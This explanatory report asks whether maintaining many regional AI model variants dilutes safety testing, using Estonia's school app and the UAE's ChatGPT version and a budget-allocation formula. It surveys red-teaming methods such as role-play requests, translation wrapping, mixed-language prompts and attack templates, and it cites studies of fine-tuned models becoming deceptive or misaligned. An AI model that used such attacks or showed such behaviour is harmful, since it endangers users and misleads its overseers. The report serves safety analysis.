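# Does Maintaining Many Regional AI Model Variants Dilute Safety Work on Each One?

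## What regional model variants are and what safety work is done on them

A regional variant is a version of an AI model, or of a service that runs on one, that a company has altered for a single country or jurisdiction. The shared model is the one from which a developer makes its variants. Before a release, developers of large models check for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, with limited staff and computing. If a developer makes twenty national versions of one model, the same effort may have to cover twenty systems. But if most of what testers learned about the shared model holds for all twenty, little is lost. How much still holds depends a good deal on what the company changed.

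Estonia has one of the few variants with a public record. Since late January 2026, upper secondary students there have had a ChatGPT-based learning app that OpenAI built with researchers at the University of Tartu. A student who asks the ordinary ChatGPT for an essay about Greek gods gets an essay. *AI Leap*, Apolitical's case study for public servants, reports that the same request in the Estonian app gets questions about what the essay is for and whether the student is pressed for time. The app's answers are short and, outside language classes, always in Estonian. Tests of ordinary ChatGPT clearly provide some evidence about this app, but they don't show whether it handles a distressed sixteen-year-old well in Estonian.

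### Why companies make regional versions

Language is the clearest reason for regional variants. Estonian has about a million speakers, and Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the AI Leap Foundation, which runs the school programme, works with the Estonian Language Institute to make OpenAI's and Google's models more accurate in it. Ivo Visak, the foundation's head, told Thian that a student in trouble needs the Estonian emergency number, 112, and that a chatbot that recommends calling 911 is no use.

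Data rules matter too. Visak says all the app's data stays within Europe. Estonia also had to amend its law in December 2025 before schools could use AI applications in formal teaching.

Elsewhere the pressure comes from content law and from governments that want their own system. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI had invited such requests in May 2025 by launching OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments data centres on their own soil and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, with a first target of ten projects (OpenAI, 2025). It was then unclear how far OpenAI would customise ChatGPT, and *OpenAI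 launches global push for democratic AI* (Axios, 2025) called this an important factor for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

### What a company can change

The word "variant" covers both shallow and deep changes to a shared model. The important factor for safety work is carry-over, the degree to which the shared model's test results also hold for the variant.

**Hosting location.** A company can run the same model, with the same instructions and filters, in a data centre inside the country. The answers should not differ, so nearly all the safety work carries over. Local hosting can change who has physical access to the machines, who can read the logs, and how soon a fix arrives. These changes create risks that testers won't find by talking to the chatbot.

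A **system prompt** is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can change the language, tone and length of responses, the role the model plays, and how readily it gives a direct answer. Much of what sets the Estonian app apart could come from such instructions, and Thian reports that AI Leap's in-house team keeps refining them in response to user feedback. Neither Thian nor Apolitical mentions altered weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), though that does not rule them out. A system prompt does not change the model's knowledge or abilities, but it can put the model in situations that nobody tried on the shared model, and a determined user can sometimes get the model to ignore its instructions.

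Input and output filters are separate programs that can check what the user types or what the model produces, and block or replace it. Some of these filters are language models that judge each message against a written policy, which includes local law, so a company can make a new regional variant by swapping the policy text. Variants made this way differ in which topics they answer and in the mistakes their filters make, since each filter will let some forbidden material through and block some harmless questions. They all use the same model and inherit any faults it has, which are called shared defects.

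**Post-trained weights.** Post-training is further training of an already trained model to change its behaviour, and fine-tuning is one form of it. The UAE government version is an example. Retraining a model from scratch for one market would be prohibitively expensive, so OpenAI adds new layers by post-training, as Albergotti describes it, and can tune for a dialect by making better use of language samples already in the original training data. In principle, post-training can change any behaviour, including fluency, political slant, what the model refuses, and things nobody meant to change. It can therefore create variant-specific defects, which are faults in the model itself that are absent from the shared model, so testers have to check whether carry-over is high rather than assume it.

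A firm can also keep its product but replace the underlying model with another company's in one market. The Galaxy S24 phones that Samsung sold in China from January 2024 used Baidu's Ernie model for features that ran on Google's Gemini elsewhere. Two such models can differ in every respect, so test results for the first are not direct evidence about the second. Testers can reuse the tests, but they have to run them all again.

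One country can have several variants at once. Albergotti reports that the UAE will keep the global ChatGPT alongside the government version. The global version will work much as it does elsewhere, but when a request involves content that Emirati law prohibits, OpenAI plans to tell the user that a legal restriction applies. Counting variants per country would group this version with the fine-tuned government model, although the two need quite different amounts of new testing.

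### OpenAI's rules for localization

On 6 February 2026, the day Albergotti's story appeared, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, which explains what a regional version may and may not change. It draws on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and sets limits at two levels.

The first level applies to every deployment, including national partnerships. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms, including weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also says it will not allow them to be used for manipulation, for targeted or large-scale exclusion, or for eroding participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

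OpenAI makes further promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A regional version may use a different language or tone, but OpenAI rules out any change to "the substance or balance of facts" in its answers. When the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI must likewise disclose anything it adds.

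It is unclear which levels apply to the UAE government version. One person who worked on it told Albergotti that the UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. In ChatGPT for consumers, that would be hard to reconcile with the promise about the balance of facts. A tool for government staff may not count as a consumer product, in which case a strict reading would apply only the first level to it. But the same statement says that the Model Spec's rules apply everywhere OpenAI deploys its models, so the strict reading may be wrong. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, and the February wording may no longer be current.

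These commitments don't show how the variants behave. At least the rule about facts can be checked, by asking the shared model and the variant the same few hundred questions in both languages and comparing the claims and omissions in their answers. Someone has to do this for each variant and repeat it when the variant changes, so a policy that limits what regional versions may do creates some safety work of its own.

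### The two projects since February 2026

About 900 students tried the Estonian app between October and December 2025, before its national release. By March 2026, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used it each week. In May, the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said roughly half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using it, according to Fintech Baltic's account of a Politico interview. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) describes the original plan to add vocational schools and a new year of tenth-graders in 2026, another 38,000 students. By September, the programme was moving into vocational schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

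Users seem lukewarm about the app. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean digest of OpenAI's November 2026 report on AI in schools, gives it a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning far more respondents would steer others away from the app than would recommend it. This affects safety indirectly, because students who dislike the local version can open the global one in another tab, where the local safeguards don't protect them.

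There seems to be no public announcement that the UAE version launched, or that OpenAI dropped it. Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that the four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education, and that the emirate also began a pilot in which AI assists with regulatory checks on food imports while officials keep the final decision. A senior official dated the start of the partnership to early 2026, according to Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026). That fits the timing of the February report, but it doesn't show that the new services run on the fine-tuned model.

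### Red-teaming, safety evaluation and interpretability

Developers rarely publish what their safety work costs, so what follows compares kinds of cost and not amounts.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. A red-teamer might pose as a worried parent to extract a dangerous recipe, or hide a forbidden request inside a translation exercise. The main cost is paying for skilled people's time, including that of biologists and security experts. A regional variant also needs testers who speak the language well enough to try slang, dialect and local euphemisms. Programs can generate attacks in bulk, which replaces some of the labour with computing, but people still have to decide what counts as harm in a given country.

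A safety evaluation is a repeatable test that measures a dangerous ability or an unwanted behaviour. Most of the human effort goes into writing the tasks, setting the scoring rules and checking that the score measures what it is meant to. After that, running the test on another model takes mostly computing, plus some human checking where the grading is hard to automate. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 behavioural criteria for the school app, and Apolitical reports that the project continuously tests the app against them and adjusts it where it falls short. This is a repeatable test of one regional variant, but it measures good tutoring, for example whether the app prompts students to catch their own mistakes. OpenAI's own evaluations cover other things, including chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks and the model's ability to act autonomously, according to the company's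 description in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

In that description, OpenAI first aligns a model to human preferences and then red-teams the resulting models. If OpenAI later post-trains one of them again for a particular country, those red-teamers will not have tested the new variant unless the company has them test it too.

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Researchers record the activity inside the network while it processes text, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. The work needs specialists, who are scarce, and access to the weights, so outsiders can study a closed model this way only with the developer's permission. It can also need a lot of computing, since some methods train a second network to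 sort the activity of the first. Because the findings describe one set of weights, they remain true of a variant that changes only the system prompt, though the new prompt may activate different parts of the network. The findings become uncertain once post-training has changed the weights.

Some safety work fits none of these three. From January to June 2026, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics used documents and interviews to examine the Estonian app and the programme around it. It identified twelve risks, including "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. AI Leap calls the analysis independent, although its own foundation commissioned it. Such a review can find problems that attacks on the chatbot would not reveal, such as a school without the means to meet its legal duties, but it doesn't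 measure how often the app gives a harmful answer.

### Scrutiny per variant and spending per variant

Scrutiny per variant is the safety work whose results are valid for one deployed variant, wherever the work was done. Spending per variant is the money, staff time and computing devoted to that variant alone. The two can differ greatly.

A low local safety budget does not prove that a developer has neglected a regional variant, because earlier testing of the shared model may still apply to it. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 hours red-teaming a shared model and 20 hours red-teaming a national version of it. If the version differs only in where it runs, nearly all the earlier findings still hold, and it has effectively had close to 1,020 hours of testing. If the developer has post-trained the weights and half the earlier findings no longer hold, the figure drops to about 520. If the product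 instead uses another company's model, which nobody else has tested, the figure is 20. Hours are a crude measure, because an hour of attacks in Estonian may uncover something that a hundred hours in English would miss.

A large local budget is also weak evidence that a variant has been tested thoroughly. AI Leap's pilot year had a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners, but the programme covers teacher training and a research study as well as the app. The total therefore doesn't show how many people tried to make the app misbehave. To estimate how thoroughly the app has been tested, one would need to know which model it runs on, what has changed since OpenAI tested that model, and which of the old results someone has checked again.

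## How a safety budget divides among variants

A short formula can show how far spending per variant falls when a developer adds regions, and how much of that loss is offset by testing the shared model. There are no published inputs for any AI company, so the numbers below are invented for illustration, and only the directions and rough proportions matter.

### Building the formula

A developer has B person-months of safety effort in total (a person-month is one person's work for a month). If it uses F of them on the shared model and divides the rest equally among n regional variants, each variant gets (B − F)/n person-months.

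Suppose the shared model starts with S shared defects, and each regional change adds D variant-specific ones. Suppose also that each person-month of testing finds about the same fraction, λ, of the defects still hidden. If λ is 0.05, a person-month finds about one defect when 20 are hidden, but finding the next one takes about two person-months when only 10 are left. The share still hidden after F person-months is e^(−λF), which halves every 14 person-months when λ is 0.05.

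If the developer fixes everything it finds, and every fix reaches every variant, the number of defects left in each variant is

S·e^(−λF) + D·e^(−λ(B−F)/n)

The first term counts shared defects. F is undivided in this term because a month spent on the shared model helps all n variants at once, assuming the improvements carry over completely, which they may not in real models. The second term counts variant-specific defects, which each variant has only its own share of the budget to address.

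The developer still has to choose F. One more person-month on the shared model removes about λ·S·e^(−λF) defects from every variant. The same month split among the variants removes about (λ/n)·D·e^(−λ(B−F)/n) from each. The best F makes these two amounts equal, which gives

F = [ln(nS/D) + λB/n] / [λ(1 + 1/n)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is larger than B, the developer should spend the whole budget on the shared model.

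### Ten variants on one budget

The table uses S = 20, D = 4, λ = 0.05 and B = 100, with the best F in each case. In the last row, the budget grows with the number of regions. Figures are rounded.

| Case | F | Spending per variant | Shared defects left | Specific defects left | Total left in each variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 variant, B = 100 | 66 | 34 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 variants, B = 100 | 80 | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
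| 10 variants, B = 280 | 97 | 18 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Going from one variant to ten on the same budget cuts each variant's own slice of spending by 94%. Scrutiny per variant, which is F plus that slice, falls much less, from 100 person-months to 82. Defects per variant still rise from 1.5 to 4.0, because nearly all the lost effort had gone into finding defects specific to one variant. Shared defects get more attention than before, since fixing one now improves ten products, so the dilution falls entirely on region-specific defects.

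Rebalancing the budget doesn't help much. If the developer leaves F at 66 after adding the nine variants, each variant ends up with 4.1 defects, compared with 4.0 at the best F. The damage is also limited, because an untested variant has only its original four specific defects. With thirty or more variants, the best plan in this example is to put all 100 person-months into the shared model.

Counting defects per variant leaves out the total. The ten variants together contain about 37 distinct defects, while the single variant had 1.5. A user in one country encounters only the about four defects in the local variant, but someone who wants to misuse the model and can reach any country's version can choose among all 37.

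The result depends heavily on D. A variant that differs only in its system prompt might add half a defect on average (D = 0.5). Going from one such variant to ten on the same budget then raises the defects in each from 0.5 to 0.6, which hardly matters. Deep post-training, of the kind Albergotti describes for the UAE government, would probably have a large D.

### When a new variant brings enough

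In the table's last row, each of the nine added variants adds 20 person-months to the budget, as might happen if a ministry paid for local testers. Each variant then gets 115 person-months of scrutiny, more than the single variant had, but ends up with 1.8 defects, slightly more than the single variant's 1.5. The extra scrutiny goes mostly to the shared model, where few defects remained, while the work specific to each variant falls from 34 person-months to 18. Getting back to 1.5 defects would require each new variant to add about 24 person-months.

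There is a simple condition for dilution if the developer keeps F fixed. Before the new variant arrives, spending per variant is (B − F)/n. If the newcomer brings b person-months, it becomes (B − F + b)/(n + 1). Multiplying out, the second figure is lower than the first exactly when

b < (B − F)/n

A new variant dilutes work on the others when it adds fewer person-months to the budget than they currently get on average. With one variant and F at 66, a second has to add 34 person-months to avoid this. With ten variants sharing 100, an eleventh has to add only 2. The required contribution falls as each variant's share shrinks, so a developer whose testers already have little time for each variant could truthfully report that its latest one diluted nothing. Dilution is better measured against the effort per variant before the expansion began.

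### Fixed costs and models of testing effort

The developer puts in the effort F once, however many variants it ships, while regional testing adds effort for each variant. When ten variants share F, the amount per variant drops from 66 person-months to 8. This is the usual argument for making many products from one base, and it is sound for shared defects.

Makers of conventional software have faced the same choice, and the saving from testing shared parts only once can be modest. Ganesan, Knodel and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing costs and benefits of different test strategies*, modelled a family of climate and flue-gas measuring devices made by the German firm Testo. They compared testing every device separately with testing the common parts once and then only the parts specific to each product. In their simulations, the second strategy saved an average of 13%, with 87% certainty. One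 reason not to expect a larger saving is that generic parts are harder to test, since they have to work in products that may not exist yet. The study measures cost but not remaining faults, so it supports only the fixed-cost half of the argument.

The closest published relative of the formula is older. Huang, Lo and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal Allocation of Testing Resources for Modular Software Systems*, divided a fixed testing effort W among the modules of a program so as to minimise

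Σ vᵢ·aᵢ·exp(−rᵢ·Wᵢ)

where aᵢ is the number of faults expected in module i, rᵢ the rate at which effort finds them, Wᵢ the effort the module gets, and vᵢ a weight for its importance. Treat the shared model as one module with weight n and each regional change as a module with weight 1, divide the sum by n, and the result is the formula above.

Their version lets the modules differ, as regional variants surely do. In the first worked example, about 50,000 units of effort are available for ten modules, and the best plan gives three of them none. One of the three has 37 expected faults, more than some modules that do get tested, but its faults are the slowest to find. Another module's faults are almost as slow to find, but it gets tested because it has 68 of them and a somewhat higher weight. A variant in a language that few available testers speak would be in a similar position. Testers would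 find few of its faults per month, so a developer that minimises total faults would leave it untested unless it had enough faults, or serious enough ones, to make up for the slow search.

Huang and colleagues also allow a floor, a minimum share of faults that testers must find in every module. With the invented numbers, a floor of half the specific defects would take about 14 person-months per variant. Ten variants would need about 139, more than the entire budget, before any testing of the shared model.

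In both formulas, one planner controls the whole budget. Regional projects often involve a developer and a local partner, who can want different things. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, that build on one provider's language model. The provider's safety training benefits every firm. Each firm can add training that benefits only itself, using examples that are more effective because they fit its own task. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture all the value its safety work creates.

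If that carries over to regional variants, F will be below its best value. With ten variants and B at 100, setting F to 40 instead of 80 leaves each variant with 5.7 defects instead of 4.0. The analogy is limited, though, because a government that commissions a national chatbot isn't competing with other governments for customers, and because Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

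The developer also chooses the size of its safety budget, B. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, with reference shares of 50, 5 and 45%. These shares come from a scenario, not from any company's accounts. Because safety starts at only 5%, moving one percentage point from customers to safety raises the safety effort by a fifth. In the ten-variant example, that increase (B = 120) lowers the defects per variant from 4.0 to 3.6. So if a developer says it has too little computing to test its variants, the shortage is partly a result of its own priorities.

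### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every fix reaches every variant. Suppose one shared fix in ten never does. With ten variants and B = 100, defects per variant rise from 4.0 to 5.9. This increase is more than half as large as the one caused by going from one variant to ten. Further testing of the shared model can't remove the added defects, because testers have already found them. Forked software has a record of fixes failing to spread, so this is a realistic worry.

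Fixes may also come late. Huang and colleagues assume that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure and introduce no new ones. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* cites a 1985 study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. If a developer waits for repeated reports, a defect that shows only in Estonian will go unfixed longer than one that shows in English, because fewer people run into it.

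The formula leaves out coordination, but in practice somebody has to brief regional testers, keep track of which variant runs which version, and pass findings back. If this takes 2 person-months per variant, it uses up almost all the time the ten variants had for their own testing. Defects per variant rise only from 4.0 to 4.4, though, because there was so little local testing to begin with. If a new region brings b person-months and uses c for coordination, only the difference counts as its contribution, so the condition for dilution becomes b − c < (B − F)/n.

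Treating all defects as equally serious is harder to defend. Giving a suicidal teenager the wrong emergency number is worse than using the wrong form of address. Counting each specific defect as five times as serious as a shared one lowers F from 80 to 51, so each variant gets 5 person-months instead of 2. Even then, the number of specific defects left falls only from 3.6 to 3.1, while the number of shared defects left roughly quadruples, to 1.6. With a budget this small, shifting effort between the shared model and the variants achieves little.

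Reordering the trials within a variant's testing may achieve much more. The method in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directs trials of AI agents towards scenarios where failures look likely and consequential, such as payments and irreversible actions. With 6% of the full trial budget, it recovered 86% of what a perfectly informed tester could have found, 3.5 times as much as the same number of trials spread evenly. A regional team with 2 person-months should work this way. The paper also warns that a scenario with few trials is unexamined, not proven safe. The same caution applies to a whole variant that gets few trials because it has shown no problems so far.

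The formula assumes that every defect is equally hard to find, so the same effort always finds the same share of those that remain. This assumption changes the answer most. Anderson starts from the same exponential for a single bug, but bugs differ in difficulty. Testers find the easy ones early, and the failure rate from the remaining bugs then falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent testing, which is far slower than an exponential.

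Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured something similar for programs that feed software many generated inputs until it crashes. They tested almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. Doubling the machines found the known bugs in half the time, but each additional new bug took a multiple of the machines needed for the one before. They assumed no coordination overhead, so the number of machines needed in practice is higher.

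The formula has this property if detection rates vary from defect to defect around the same average of 0.05. If they follow an exponential distribution, the share of defects still hidden after F person-months is 1/(1 + λF) instead of e^(−λF). With a budget of 100 person-months, a single variant is left with 6.0 hidden defects, and ten variants sharing that budget are left with 7.3 each. The best plan does no separate testing on the ten variants, because the shared model still has so many hard-to-find defects.

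When each new variant brings 20 person-months, the result reverses. Ten variants sharing 280 person-months have 4.7 defects left each, fewer than the single variant had. Expansion makes every variant safer in this case only because the developer can move over half of the new effort to the shared model. If each region's 20 person-months go to its own variant, about 6.1 defects remain in each and no variant is safer than the single one was. A national partner that insists on spending its money on its own version loses most of the benefit of pooling, and so do all the other partners.

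Anderson gives a reason to think that adding a region helps more than the extra testing hours alone would. When one person has tested software until it seems reliable, a second tester often finds several new bugs quickly, because testers have different habits and skills. Testers in a new country may likewise find shared defects that the developer's own staff had stopped finding. Some defects, though, may be impossible for any tester to find. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models extinction risk with an exponential like the one above, plus a share that no spending can remove, which is half in the baseline. If half of all defects are like that, going from one variant to ten raises the number left in each from 12.7 to 14.0, of which 12 would remain at any budget.

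### How strong a clean result is

Dividing the testing effort among variants also makes a clean result for each one weaker evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts are enough for a more than 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

Suppose a developer can afford to have people write and grade 3,000 prompts in local languages. With ten variants, each gets 300 prompts, which is just enough to test for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts. With thirty variants, each gets 100, and a variant with that harm rate would pass 37% of the time. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a variant that has it would pass 5% of the time when tested on all 3,000 prompts and 74% of the time when tested on 300. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, dividing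 the budget makes almost no difference, because even all 3,000 prompts would miss it 97% of the time.

Splitting a prompt budget weakens testing most for harms of moderate frequency. For the rarest and possibly worst harms, a clean result on a prompt set this size is weak evidence whether there is one variant or thirty. Kaur proposes better attacks instead of more prompts. In an illustrative calculation, one failed attempt by a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. A few skilled red-teamers who know the country could therefore help a small variant more than its proportional share of a large prompt set.

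## How much testing of the shared model still holds for a variant

The formula in the last section assumes that improvements to the shared model carry over in full to every variant. Post-training can undo some of them, because it changes the same weights that the developer's safety training adjusted.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how large the loss can be. They started with a version of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B that had no safety training, and taught it to refuse harmful requests using 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 school maths problems. Nothing in the maths data was harmful, but afterwards the model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of the requests in three standard sets of harmful prompts (the attack success rate). The rate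 was 46.4% after fine-tuning on Python code instead, and 6.2% after fine-tuning on labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative.

The effects of the same safety training mostly survived further training on one harmless task but were largely lost after another. Someone who had red-teamed the model before the maths training would have had little idea how it behaved afterwards.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

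In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples could break its safety training, and that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data could weaken it too (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the answers in the training examples more likely. If the examples include no harmful requests, the training objective doesn't reward the model for refusing them. For example, training on maths problems favours a change that improves the model's maths even if it also weakens its refusals. Alssum and colleagues treat this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one.

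In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which training examples do most to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, which included few refusals. According to earlier work that they build on, further training tends to have this effect because a model sees far more text in pretraining, where it first learns to predict text, than in safety training. For each of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they computed the gradient, whose size shows how strongly that example would change the weights. They then trained copies of a model on 3,000 examples each.

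Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 2.1% before this training. The rate was 5.8% after training on examples with medium-sized gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection and 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients. Llama-3.1-8B started at 3.2% and rose to 4.9%, 9.8% and 15.1%, respectively. Copies trained on the examples with the largest gradients also produced outputs slightly closer to the pretrained model's, as the account predicts.

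The high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where a safety-trained model would have written a paragraph. National exam questions and official forms have many short answers, so this could matter for regional variants. But answer length can't be the only factor, because the film reviews in Alssum's experiment needed one-word answers and did the least damage of the three tasks.

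A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still recognise them as harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning of models that take speech and other sound as input suppressed refusals but left the detection of harmful requests intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning chat models disrupts a mechanism near the output that produces refusals, which would explain why safety training is so easy to break and fairly easy to restore.

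### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including advising users to electrocute themselves (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it.

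In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in open models. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. When they trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned.

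Domingues and colleagues tried 13 training sets on eight open models. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate after, r′, and computed

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means every answer is now bad. The results cover only questions outside the subject of the training data. Averaged over all behaviours and training sets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Deception was the most consistent problem, with a Δ of at least 0.33 in seven of the eight models.

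Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models are worse affected (a correlation of 0.67), while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. However, the largest model in the Domingues study has 70 billion weights, so they could not have seen an effect that begins at 200 billion.

As a control, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, and Δ stayed near zero. This is reassuring for most regional variants, because a company that fine-tunes on accurate Estonian text is in the same position as the control group, at least for this kind of damage.

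Tests of the shared model may not hold for a variant that a government has trained to give slanted answers. Training on answers that flatter the user gave an average Δ of 0.33, and training on made-up answers gave 0.31. It is an open question whether training on a government's political line would have the same effect, but that material is more like those two training sets than accurate schoolwork is.

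Good test results for the shared model give little assurance that a variant will behave well after fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, and all of them became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had started out much better behaved. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the better-behaved models deteriorated more.

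A short retest can also miss the change. In Domingues's tests, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, although they had become more discriminatory (Δ = 0.18). Models trained on wrong maths answers also gave none, although they had become more deceptive (Δ = 0.31).

### Languages the testers didn't use

Even without any post-training, a test in English may say little about the same model in Estonian or Thai. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, put 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages to models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, ten times each. Many were small or older models. With different sampling settings, there were 61 configurations in all. They modelled the chance of a safe answer from model j to prompt i in language L as

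P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ turns any number into a probability and αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The model's general robustness is θⱼ, and βᵢ is the difficulty of the prompt in English. The other three terms belong to the language: δⱼL is this model's particular strength or weakness in it, γL the difficulty of the language for all models, and τᵢL the extra difficulty of this one prompt in it. All three are zero in English by definition. However many English tests a developer runs, it learns only about θ and β.

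Earlier work had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. GPT models often fit that pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English, including all those from Grok and DeepSeek. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The researchers checked whether Grok had simply misunderstood the prompts and found that it had in only 2.2% of cases. English results therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how safe a model is in other languages.

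The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives attack success rates by language for eight open models. In each of ten languages from Albanian to Dutch, attacks on a 27-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded less than 1% of the time. For the 70-billion-weight version of Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, the rate ranged from 7.9% in Arabic to 20.6% in Bulgarian.

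Filters also work less well in some languages than in others, which matters because some regional variants differ from the shared model only in their filters. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as detectors of harmful text in seven Southeast Asian languages. On ordinary harmful prompts, the average score in these languages was 5.7 points lower (out of 100) than in English, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest.

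Some of the failures had nothing to do with translation. One test prompt, written in English, asked for a post insisting that Thailand's sky lantern festival doesn't disturb flights. The Thai annotators considered this harmful, but the filter Llama Guard let it through. A translated English test set would probably not contain such a prompt.

People also mix languages within a sentence, which is normal in much of Africa. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but a regional test that uses only the pure standard language would still miss the way many people type.

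### National models compared with their originals

Adapting a model to a language could close such gaps or open new ones. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report the largest controlled experiment in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless training examples with the help of a language model, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion weights) on each version. They measured how often each model complied with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language used to fine-tune it.

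Fine-tuning Google's Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on a Portuguese translation of the same data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in a language other than English generally made the model comply with fewer harmful requests in English, so retesting only in English would have made the adapted model look safer than the original.

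The smaller Gemma-3-1B got worse almost everywhere. Its compliance with Portuguese requests rose from 17.7% to 60.3% after Portuguese training, and still rose to 42.5% with gentler training settings. Qwen3-0.6B instead refused more, though Hawkins and colleagues suspect that this tiny model was simply breaking down.

These were laboratory models, but *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two real national models with the model they came from, Llama3-8B. The two are Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, and Nordic-Llama3, from the research institute AI Sweden. Each model was given ten harmful requests, each wrapped in 75 known attack templates. The attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time on the original Llama, and two to three times as often on the national models.

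Tasawong and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their tables include three models from SEA-LION, a Singaporean project for Southeast Asian languages, along with the open models whose names they carry:

| Original and regional version | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, regional version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B, SEA-LION v3 70B | 82.9% | 91.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SEA-LION v3 9B | 85.7% | 88.7% |
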